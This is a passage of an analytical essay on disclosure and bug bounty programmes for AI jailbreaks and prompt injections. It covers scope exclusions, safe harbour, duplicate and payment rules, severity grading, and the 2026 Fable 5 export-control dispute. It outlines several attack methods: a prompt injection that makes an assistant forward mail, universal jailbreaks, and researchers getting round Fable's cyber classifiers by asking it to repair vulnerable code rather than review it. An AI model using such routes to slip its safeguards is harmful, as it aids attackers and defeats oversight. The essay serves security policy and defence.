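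Google's point about infinitely many jailbreaks is probably true of individual prompts but less convincing for techniques, because many prompts can share one template, as the simulation attacks in the 2026 contest did. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also object that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The same argument would exclude prompt injection, which may never have a complete remedy either. Vendors accept prompt injection when it harms an identifiable user, so the lack of a complete fix can't be why they treat jailbreaks differently.

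In its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, Google describes abuse risks as "often inherent to product features" to explain why it should usually add protections against large-scale misuse rather than disable the feature. The same rules put abuse risks in scope. Piao and colleagues, who took their paper's title from this widely quoted statement, treat it instead as a reason for excluding content safety problems. Google has separate reasons for excluding jailbreaks, but the statement doesn't show that Google rejects every problem without a simple fix.

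OpenAI may accept flaws outside its listed categories if they have a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A technique that exploits a weakness in how all current models follow instructions is unlikely to have such steps, so more fundamental weaknesses may be harder to report under this exception.

Other vendors argue that bad output isn't a security impact. Piao and colleagues counted eight vendors that cited a lack of demonstrable impact and seven that called the behaviour expected. Asana, a project management software company, excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact". That is a fair standard for a chatbot that can only produce text. But when the same model runs an agent with access to files or accounts, a technique that defeats its safeguards may have effects that the chatbot's vendor never sees. The model developer is better placed to ask about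 those products, but most current rules let it reject the report based on the chatbot alone.

Five vendors cited poor reproducibility. Google explains that closely related models can respond differently, and that a fault can disappear and return as training changes. Even with a clear video, staff who can't reproduce a fault don't know whether they or the reporter made a mistake, or whether the fault appears only once in a hundred attempts. A transferable technique could reduce this doubt, because repeated success on several companies' models makes an error by the reporter less likely. Each vendor would still need to measure how often the technique works on its own product.

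Google said that jailbreaks have real negative effects, and it planned grants for selected researchers to study how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

### The British proposal for safeguard bypasses

In 2025 two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), examined whether vulnerability disclosure could work for jailbreaks, which they call "safeguard bypasses". Their joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*, supports programmes that would accept them. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* names the two types as Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes and Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes. The proposal draws on the NCSC's research and on AISI's work with the 2025 Gray Swan contest, which AISI helped to judge.

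The two bodies set conditions. A developer should already have mature processes for security and disclosure, since otherwise it might mishandle the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists further ones:

- The scope should be clear enough for participants to know what counts as success.
- The developer should review its safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before launching the programme.
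- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing conversations.

OpenAI's ten questions show how a programme can meet the condition on scope, but a fixed target excludes techniques with other effects. The condition on internal review could help with known transferable techniques, because a developer could test published ones itself instead of waiting for someone to report each one. Unique identifiers would help a developer follow a report through its own system, but two developers would need a shared identifier to recognise that they had received the same technique.

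The NCSC and AISI also warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't in itself make a model safer. They left open how to judge severity without knowing where a model is deployed, and asked whether collaboration across the sector could help with attacks that transfer between models and programmes. Under the proposal, programmes would accept more jailbreaks, but each developer would still run its own programme.

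### Reports outside the programmes

Vendors that exclude jailbreaks often still ask for reports of them. Anthropic's public bounty rules give an e-mail address for jailbreaks, and its general disclosure policy gives a different one. xAI directs reports of model issues to its safety address. Such addresses usually come without the reply times, tracking or rewards of a formal programme.

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak to xAI's safety address. He attached screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply and could not find out whether anyone had read the report. This is his own account of a single case, and xAI may have acted on the report without telling him.

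Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may stay silent because a written record of a known danger could later help someone sue them for negligence. Legal scholars raised this concern in 2024. Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer no evidence that it influenced xAI, and having too few staff to handle the inbox would explain the company's silence equally well.

Google relies on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can mark a response as unsafe or report illegal content. Neither tool lets the user describe a jailbreak method, and neither guarantees a reply. Google would therefore learn about individual bad answers and would have to work out whether they came from one technique.

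### Safe harbour

Excluding an attack from a programme can also weaken the finder's legal protection. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research and disclosure that follow the policy in good faith, but reserves the right to decide what qualifies. The policy excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from its scope but welcomes reports of jailbreaks, so it is unclear whether the promise covers the testing needed to produce such a report.

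Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same uncertainty at other companies. Testing for harmful output usually breaks a developer's usage policy, and a safe harbour written for security research may not cover a jailbreak that the company says isn't a security issue. Piao and colleagues found safe harbour clauses in 67% of policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18% of those that didn't. The 67% figure is less reassuring for jailbreak researchers, since most policies that mention jailbreaks put them out of scope.

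On 20 January 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne introduced a safe harbour specifically for AI research. It covers tests of model behaviour, unintended outputs and ways around safeguards. HackerOne (2026) says that organisations adopting it must treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised work.

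Organisations must opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for conventional security research is on by default in new programmes. HackerOne's record for Anthropic's closed disclosure programme lists the older safe harbour as active and has no value for the AI one. The record doesn't show which safe harbours apply to Anthropic's current programmes.

Adopting the AI safe harbour does not change a programme's scope, so a vendor can promise not to sue people who test for jailbreaks and still reject all their reports. This separation is useful because a company with good reasons not to pay for jailbreaks has no need to threaten the people who find them. HackerOne also recommends that safe harbour cover good-faith research by default and that organisations not decide alone what counts as good faith, but Anthropic's wording lets Anthropic decide this alone.

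The protection is weaker for research on transferable techniques because it applies only to systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. A deployer that adopts it but builds its product on another company's model can't authorise tests on the developer's behalf. A researcher who wants to know whether a technique works on eight vendors' systems needs permission from all eight, and possibly from the developers of the underlying models. Yet Anthropic asks anyone who finds a flaw in several AI services to send each organisation a separate report, which is hard to do without first testing each service.

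A company's promise also doesn't bind public prosecutors. CyberScoop notes that the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer crime law. Jailbreak testing is less certain to count as security research when the vendors say that jailbreaks aren't security flaws.

Researchers may lose access to a model long before anyone threatens to sue them. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who demonstrated flaws. A ban would especially damage research on recurring techniques, because the researcher could no longer check whether a technique still worked on that company's next model.

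## How programmes count duplicates and pay for a repeated technique

Bug bounties pay for new information, so a valid report can earn nothing. A programme usually pays only the first person to report a flaw, pays once for reports with the same cause, and pays nothing for a flaw it already knows about. Some programmes have further terms for a mistake that recurs throughout a product. A researcher whose technique works in a dozen products may face these rules with every vendor, and each vendor applies them without seeing the reports sent to the others.

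### First reports and known issues

Google closes a report as a duplicate if "you or another external researcher already reported" the issue. It also closes reports of issues its own staff found first. Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program*, which covers Firefox and other Mozilla software, instead splits the bounty between outside researchers who report the same bug within 48 hours, and gives something extra to the author of a better report.

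Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) reserves seven days for the company's automated methods to find a flaw, because duplicates had increased and some researchers were racing to report flaws before those tools found them. An AI developer could adopt a similar rule for jailbreaks. If it ran every published attack on each new model, it would already know about many of the techniques that outsiders report.

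Mozilla also runs the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN), a bounty programme for flaws in many companies' AI models and products. Under terms updated in October 2026, 0DIN splits the bounty for a flaw of medium or higher severity among people who report it within seven days. For a low-severity flaw, the first reporter gets the full amount, the second gets half, the third gets 20%, and later reporters get only credit.

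Duplicates can be useful to a vendor even when it doesn't pay for them. CERT/CC notes that a flaw found independently by several people is probably easy to find, so attackers may have found it too, which can justify publishing sooner. It cites a study that found an annual rediscovery rate of 22% for Android flaws in 2015 and 2016. But this reasoning requires independent reports, and jailbreaks often circulate online in slightly different versions, so two reporters may have copied the same post. If one of them writes to Google and the other to OpenAI, neither company sees a duplicate.

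Rules on known issues also affect techniques that recur. 0DIN accepts only original, non-public flaws that affect the latest generation of models. Showing that a jailbreak published in 2025 still works on a 2026 model is useful for understanding the new model, but it doesn't qualify because the technique is no longer new.

### One payment per fix

Programmes generally treat two reports as describing the same flaw if one fix would deal with both. Anderson gives this test in guidance for the bug bounty platform Intigriti, telling programmes to ask whether "the fix for the first report would have fixed the other report as well".

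Bugcrowd's *Introduction to Bug Bounty Duplicates* gives three principles: "Touch the code (or make a change), pay the bug", "Similar != same" and "Many != systemic", where "!=" means "is not equal to". The platform illustrates them with conventional web flaws:

- Ten SQL injection flaws scattered across an application usually need ten fixes, so they earn ten payments.
- Fifteen reports of pages that run an attacker's script may involve only three faulty parameters. They then usually earn three payments.
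- If a site has no protection against forged requests on any of its 50 pages, one change may protect them all, so only the first report earns a payment. If 45 pages have the protection and five lack it, each of the five is a separate flaw.

HackerOne's *Detailed Platform Standards* has a different practical rule for systemic issues, updated in January 2026. Programmes should "fully reward the first three reports that point to a systemic issue" and then pay a single discretionary bonus for the rest. In its example, a researcher who sends seven reports of the same weakness in different parts of a small web application receives three full payments and a bonus. With rewards of $5,000, that would be $15,000 plus the bonus, compared with $5,000 under Bugcrowd's rule for systemic issues.

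A later report can still earn the full amount on HackerOne if it requires a substantially different fix or shows that the problem extends to distinct systems, such as "separate product lines". HackerOne also suggests a bonus for a report that maps many or all of the affected places. Both provisions could help someone who traces an AI technique through one company's products, but not across several companies, because each programme pays only for its own systems. Programmes may also opt out of HackerOne's standards.

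### What a root cause is in a language model

It is harder to say what a single fix would be for an attack on a language model. Suppose that a prompt injection makes an assistant forward a user's mail. The cause could lie in the product, the model, the developer's training methods or the way all current models process text, and each answer gives a different number of flaws:

| Supposed cause | Possible fix | Reports that would count as one flaw |
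|---|---|---|
| The product lets the assistant send mail without asking | A confirmation step | Those about that product |
| The model learned to obey this kind of text | Retraining the model | Those about every product that uses the model |
| The developer's training methods produce the same weakness in several models | Different training methods | Those about all the affected models from that developer |
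| Models don't separate instructions from data | No complete fix known | Those about prompt injection on any model |

Under the broadest definition of a duplicate, every prompt injection repeats a known flaw, so no new one would earn a bounty. OpenAI doesn't go that far, since it pays for prompt injections that reliably lead to harm in its products. Under the narrowest definition, a model's developer might receive a separate report of the same weakness for each product that uses the model.

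Asking whether one fix would cover both reports also assumes that the vendor can tell what a fix did. A vendor can retrain a model against one jailbreak and then try a second one on the new version. But retraining changes many behaviours at once, so the second jailbreak may stop working for unrelated reasons. It may also just become less reliable. If its success rate fell from 60% to 20%, the vendor would have to decide whether the fix had covered it.

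Bugcrowd bases rewards on the changes that the underlying code needs. It doesn't count a firewall rule as a fix, because the rule blocks suspicious requests before they reach a web application but leaves the faulty code in place, and attackers often find a way around it. A safety classifier also blocks requests without changing the model behind it, so by analogy, ten jailbreaks that one classifier update blocks could still count as ten flaws. The analogy is imperfect because nobody can count the changes a model would need the way a programmer can count faulty lines of code, and because some developers treat the classifier as the main safeguard and pay researchers specifically to get past it.

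HackerOne treats a way around the fix for a resolved report as a new vulnerability. In one of its examples, a company blocks an attack with a firewall rule, a researcher gets through with different text, and the company pays the same bounty again. Under this rule, a slightly reworded jailbreak could earn a second full bounty. If the company had never marked the original report as resolved, the same rewording might count as a duplicate. A vendor that doubts it can ever fix jailbreaks would therefore save money by leaving such reports open.

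Programmes for universal jailbreaks mostly avoid these questions by paying for a result. Anthropic defined a jailbreak as universal if it could make the model answer "a defined number of specific harmful questions". In its 2025 campaign for GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that cleared all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team that cleared them with several prompts. OpenAI didn't have to compare the causes of two successful jailbreaks, because it promised the main reward only for the first. However, a second jailbreak that used an unrelated method might have needed its own fix. Bugcrowd's principle would be a reason to pay for it in full, but OpenAI said only that it might give smaller awards for partial success.

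### An illustration with twelve products

The choice of what to count can change the total payment twelvefold. Suppose a technique works in 12 products from 12 deployers. The products use four models from three developers, and each payment is $5,000.

| Payment for each | Number of payments | Total | Who pays | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 12 | $60,000 | The 12 deployers | Testing many products |
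| Model | 4 | $20,000 | The developers, one of which pays twice | Testing every model |
| Developer | 3 | $15,000 | The three developers equally | Reporting to every developer |
| Technique | 1 | $5,000 | The first recipient, or a shared fund | Finding something new |

Paying per product puts the cost on companies that can't retrain the models. It could still be worth the money, because each company learns whether its own product is exposed and can add protections. But the finder earns 12 times as much as they would if paid per technique, for what may be a single idea, while someone who finds a more dangerous technique in a single product earns only $5,000.

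The $60,000 total also depends on all 12 deployers running bounties and accepting the report. About 40% of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied offered bounties. At that rate, about five of the 12 would offer them. Those five would pay about $25,000 in total, or less if some of them exclude the technique.

The order of reporting can reduce the total further. HackerOne tells researchers who find a new flaw in a third-party component to report it to the component's owner first. They may not tell programmes that use the component until the details are public, a patch is available, or the owner or HackerOne has agreed. If a language model counts as a component, the finder would have to report to the three developers first.

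Under the same standards, a programme should pay for a report about someone else's component if the report was useful to it, for example by letting it patch earlier than planned. A deployer that adds a confirmation step in response has clearly got some value from the report, and more than one that only waits for the developer's next model. If all three developers and all 12 deployers paid, the finder would receive $75,000.

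Other rules could limit the researcher to a single payment. GitHub, which hosts software projects, refuses to pay for vulnerabilities "disclosed to third-party before being submitted to our program". GitHub states this rule in answer to a question about vulnerability brokers, so it may not apply to a researcher who first tells the developer of a model that GitHub uses. But if all 12 deployers had the same rule and applied it strictly, only the first to hear of the technique would pay.

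Payment per technique avoids this problem but gives the finder no reason to test a second model. If the three developers shared the cost equally, each would pay about $1,667. If they quadrupled the reward to $20,000, matching the total under payment per model, each would pay about $6,667. They would first need to agree that they had received the same technique, and someone would have to collect and distribute the money.

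### What programmes pay

In 2024 OpenAI still had a policy of not paying for reports of most problems with model behaviour, although it said it might occasionally reward academic research on model safety. A paper usually describes a technique once, however many models the technique affects, so this exception was close to payment per technique.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty now pays up to $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. To earn the highest reward, a report must describe a severe, consistently reproducible issue and include clear recommendations for dealing with it. A researcher can easily recommend adding a confirmation step to a product but will struggle to recommend a change to a model whose training they know little about. SecurityWeek reported that the programme runs on Bugcrowd and follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty,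 with some additions.

OpenAI pays far more for universal jailbreaks in biology. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened in April, offering $25,000 for the first jailbreak that cleared five questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and made the campaign an ongoing private programme. Testing on GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope.

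Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that got past new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Google's AI programme has a top base reward of $20,000, which multipliers and a novelty bonus can raise to $30,000. Microsoft has extended its bounties to all its products and to third-party code, according to a news item that accompanies Woollacott's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. That could matter for products built on another company's model, if Microsoft treats a model as third-party code.

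0DIN's *Program Scope* lists lower rewards for jailbreaks ($500 to $1,000) than for escaping the restricted environment in which a model runs code ($2,500) or extracting a closed model's parameters ($15,000).

| Programme | Published reward | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Up to $7,500 | A severe flaw in an OpenAI product |
| OpenAI, biology programme | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 |
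| Anthropic, classifier test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Up to $25,000 | A universal jailbreak for dangerous weapons topics |
| Google, AI programme | Up to $30,000, including bonuses | A flaw in a Google AI product |
| 0DIN, jailbreaks | $500–$1,000 | A jailbreak of one or more vendors' models |

OpenAI's reward for a jailbreak of one model is thus at least 50 times 0DIN's listed reward for one that may work on many. OpenAI's task is harder, since participants must defeat safeguards for a particularly dangerous subject. But the rewards also differ because OpenAI is paying to protect its own model, while no single company gets the full benefit of a report about many companies' models.

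These amounts may change. Parsons (2026) writes in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* that supply and demand for AI security skills are "not yet benchmarked". Parsons, chief operating officer of Intigriti, which sells bounty services, recommends extra rewards for worst-case outcomes and for particular types of flaw, including safeguard bypasses.

### Whether 0DIN pays more for techniques that affect several models

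0DIN appears to treat a technique as one finding however many models it affects. Of 31 disclosures listed by 0DIN, 29 have titles that begin with "Multiple Model" and name a single tactic. The other two each concern one vendor.

The programme's scoring system gives credit for breadth. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, the share of tested vendors affected contributes 25% of a jailbreak's score, and the share of tested models contributes 15%. 0DIN caps the counts at five vendors and 31 models. If it tested that many, a jailbreak that worked on only one model would get about 0.5 points for breadth on the ten-point scale:

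10 × (0.25 × 1/5 + 0.15 × 1/31) ≈ 0.55

A jailbreak that worked on all of them would get 4 points. The rest of the score depends on how many forbidden subjects it covers and how useful the answers are.

It is less clear that a higher score brings more money. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty* places attacks that are "reproducible across models from different providers" in the medium tier, at $2,500, and a simple refusal bypass on one model in the low tier, at $500. By those figures, an attack that works across providers would earn five times as much. But the scope page limits jailbreaks to $1,000, and the programme's terms state only that bounties are discretionary and that jailbreaks start at low to high severity.

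0DIN's published results suggest that affecting several models doesn't by itself raise a jailbreak's severity grade. A March 2026 copy of its *Public Disclosures* includes ten jailbreaks that each affected several models, and 0DIN graded all ten as low severity, which generally earns up to $500. These ten may not be typical, because 0DIN publishes a model flaw only once it no longer has a material effect on mainstream models. An October 2025 copy counted 92 public reports and 790 hidden ones, and the hidden reports could include more serious jailbreaks.

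0DIN's policy is clearer for attacks on agents. *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) distinguishes attacks on one product, on a class of products, and on products from several vendors and categories. The highest rewards go to attacks that work across platforms and let an outsider run code without any action by the victim. Eddings doesn't say how much of the reward is for breadth, so an attack on one important product might earn nearly as much.

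Since March 2026, 0DIN has required jailbreaks to work in at least two categories of forbidden content to be eligible. It also rejects jailbreaks that work only on Grok, Mistral or Command R, because it considers those models too willing to give forbidden answers.

In the illustration, if the technique were a jailbreak, 0DIN would pay the finder $500 to $1,000 in total, according to its scope page. The finder would at least be paid for a technique that no single vendor owns. 0DIN uses the findings to sell attack-testing tools and early access to reports, so its customers help fund the bounties. Those customers get access "hundreds of days" before the public, which may give 0DIN a commercial reason to keep reports hidden for longer.

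### What researchers gain by splitting, waiting, selling or publishing

Under per-instance rules, a researcher can often earn more by dividing a finding into separate reports. Reporting separately to each vendor is normal, since each company needs to know about its own product. Within one programme, though, a researcher may file several reports about what they know to be one problem. HackerOne's three-report rule limits the gain from doing this, and Bugcrowd's rule removes it if a single fix resolves every instance.

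0DIN's scale for low-severity duplicates might also reward sharing a technique with friends. If three people reported the same $500 jailbreak, they would receive $500, $250 and $100, a total of $850. 0DIN checks government identification before it pays, which should stop one person from posing as three but wouldn't stop three people from working together. This risk is inferred from the payment rules, not from documented abuse. For more serious flaws, the reporters split one bounty, which removes most of the gain.

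There is some evidence that easy payments attract poor reports. Sophos' *The unintended consequences of rewarding beg bounty hunters* describes someone who rewarded a trivial report and then received five to ten times as many reports of little or no value. This is one case and involved conventional security reports, but jailbreak variants are at least as easy to produce. Pearson and Russchen write in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal* that duplicates take up analysts' time and delay work on new findings. They work for HackerOne and are promoting its tool for detecting duplicates, so they have a reason to emphasise the problem.

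Researchers can also earn more by waiting to claim a reward. A researcher who found a universal biology jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in May 2026 could have claimed $25,000 at once or $50,000 in July. Waiting would have had the higher expected payout only if the jailbreak had more than a 50% chance of still working and qualifying for the reward in July. Researchers couldn't have known that the reward would double, but they could expect OpenAI to run further programmes for later models.

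If only the first success on each model earns the full reward, a researcher with two different techniques has a stronger reason to submit one now and save the other for the next model. The saved technique may stop working by then. Attacks from the 2026 contest succeeded much less often on the newer Gemini model than on the older one.

HackerOne's standards say that researchers "must not attempt to stockpile bypasses" and suggest a bonus for reports that include extra bypasses. The bonus is probably more useful than the ban, because a company can't know what a researcher has kept back. The ban is evidence that HackerOne takes stockpiling seriously, but it doesn't show that people withhold AI jailbreaks. Mozilla reports the opposite behaviour in its own bounty programme, where researchers hurry to report flaws before the company's tools find them.

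A researcher can also choose between buyers. 0DIN pays up to $15,000 for an agent attack, twice the maximum of OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, but OpenAI's biology programme pays far more for a qualifying jailbreak than 0DIN would. Selling to one buyer may rule out another, since 0DIN wants unreported flaws and some vendors, such as GitHub, won't pay for a flaw that a third party heard about first. Researchers might also sell jailbreaks to criminals, but how often they do so and at what price is conjecture. Jailbreaks that anyone can adapt from public examples probably sell for little.

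A finder who publishes a jailbreak loses no money if no programme would have paid for it, and may gain recognition or an academic paper. Private programmes discourage publication. Anthropic, for example, forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, so someone who wants to publish may have to give up the chance of a large reward. Parsons notes that researchers also value recognition and prompt communication, which cost a vendor much less than a $50,000 bounty.

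### The vendors' case against paying for every variant

OpenAI excluded model safety issues from its first bounty, launched in 2023, saying they were "not individual, discrete bugs", TechTarget reported. A bounty normally pays for information that lets a vendor remove a flaw. If every rewording of a jailbreak earned a payment and none led to a lasting fix, the vendor could keep paying without limit and gain little.

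At $500 per text, the 63 similar attacks from one participant in the 2026 contest would cost a programme $31,500. They would cost $1,500 and perhaps a bonus under HackerOne's rule for systemic issues, and $500 under payment per technique. Software can also generate jailbreaks, as in Mitra's tests on the Gemma models, so programmes that paid per text would soon be paying for the output of other people's software.

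Eddings adds that a jailbreak limited to one kind of content probably exploits a narrow gap in a model's training, which the vendor can patch without learning much about other weaknesses. This is a reasonable basis for 0DIN's two-category requirement, although a jailbreak that gets detailed help with one dangerous weapon may matter more than one that works for several minor subjects.

These objections are convincing reasons not to pay for every prompt, but much weaker reasons not to pay once for a technique. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered large rewards for universal jailbreaks that met fixed targets, so they can evidently define a result worth paying for and limit what they spend.

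Programmes would still need a way to decide when a variant is different enough to earn another payment. HackerOne's standards suggest a test, because they treat a later report as high value if it "directly changes or informs the required remediation strategy". A developer could pay in full for a jailbreak that its planned retraining or classifier update would miss, and pay a small bonus for one that the update would catch. Researchers would have to trust the developer's result, because only the developer can test a jailbreak against the update before its release. The test would also give no credit for showing that a technique works on three rivals' models, since this rarely changes what the developer has to do to its own.

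## How the severity of a jailbreak is graded

Vendors use severity grades to decide which flaws to fix first and, in many bounties, how much to pay. For conventional software, they often start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks have no agreed equivalent. In June 2026 Anthropic and the American government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the government restricted access to two of the company's models. The dispute led Anthropic and others to propose common scales.

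### Why CVSS fits badly

A CVSS base score combines how easily someone can exploit a flaw with the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. For a flaw like the one in curl, both depend mainly on the faulty code. For a prompt injection, they depend on the product around the model, so the hidden line on the recipe page is harmless in a plain chatbot but serious in an agent with access to email. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) treats the same jailbreak as a different kind of risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can act on a company's production systems.

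A technique therefore has no single CVSS score. If it works in twenty products, it may have twenty scores, and a vendor whose product only outputs text can correctly give it a low score.

A jailbreak that affects none of the three properties gets a base score of 0, no matter how much its output might endanger third parties.

Resilient Cyber points out that even for ordinary software, CVSS leaves out whether attackers are using a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed to them. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS and now uses a decision framework that includes such factors. Organisations can adjust a CVSS score to their own systems, but Resilient Cyber expects most won't do this for jailbreaks, since most never did it for software.

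Microsoft grades flaws in AI systems with its own severity table, which requires a deterministic output for one type of attack. Microsoft's threat researchers say the consequences of a jailbreak depend on what the safeguards were meant to prevent, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. By that reasoning, the same technique could deserve different grades in two Microsoft products.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, with an initial focus on agents. The system had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. Resilient Cyber recommends that OWASP host a jailbreak scale, but its writer is a founding member of the OWASP project.

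### Claude Fable 5 and the export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June 2026. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

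On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its reasons for testing Fable are unclear. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. According to Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, it is also unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. Anthropic may therefore have had little time to respond before the government heard.

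Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, an Anthropic source told Axios. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the letter cited a 2018 export control law and a risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that it threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

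The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. The government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using.

Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to report malicious activity. In his letter, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported.

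### What Amazon's researchers found

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the fullest outside description of Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the company's founder, wrote it after reading the report at Anthropic's request. The researchers collected open-source code with known vulnerabilities and wrote new code with deliberate ones. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

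A model has to find a flaw before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same approach to find flaws in other people's code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in one case, Fable also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic tried to reproduce the results on other models. Less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

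These tests are good evidence that the code in Amazon's report gave attackers little new, but weaker evidence about the technique, because the underlying model is more capable than the other eight. A request that led Fable to repair simple flaws might also have led it to find difficult ones that the others would miss. Anthropic gives no results for the technique on harder code, though such results would have addressed the government's concern more directly.

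### The dispute over how serious it was

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, gave its account on X the day after the order. He considered the technique serious by definition because it got past the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). An official told Axios that other models did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos.

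The news site Semafor reported that the government also suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about it.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called Amazon's technique a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without any bypass, and that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It later explained that it sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. It considered the technique minor because the technique reached only this "safety margin" of probably harmless requests.

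Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a bypass. Defenders find flaws, repair them and test the repairs every day, and she argued that Anthropic could not remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, though she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Nearly 150 security specialists signed an open letter calling on the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. According to the letter, Mythos-class models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. By Moussouris's account, her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their support mostly concerns what AI models in general can do.

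Anthropic and the government could both have been right about the facts, because they graded different things. Anthropic graded the output the researchers had obtained, while the government graded the model ability that the safeguard restricted, assuming that anyone who got past the safeguard once might get further. Anyone writing a severity scale would have to decide which of these to grade.

Anthropic thought the finding minor, but it trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also says that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic does not claim that CAISI verified the 99% figure, although Resilient Cyber writes that it did. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

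When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could produce the same exploit demonstration, so the change may do little to hinder an attacker. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that defenders now had to use a weaker model for some of their daily work, and that other American developers were under pressure to add similar restrictions.

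### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
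| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works for | It works for a single vulnerability | It works for many different ones |
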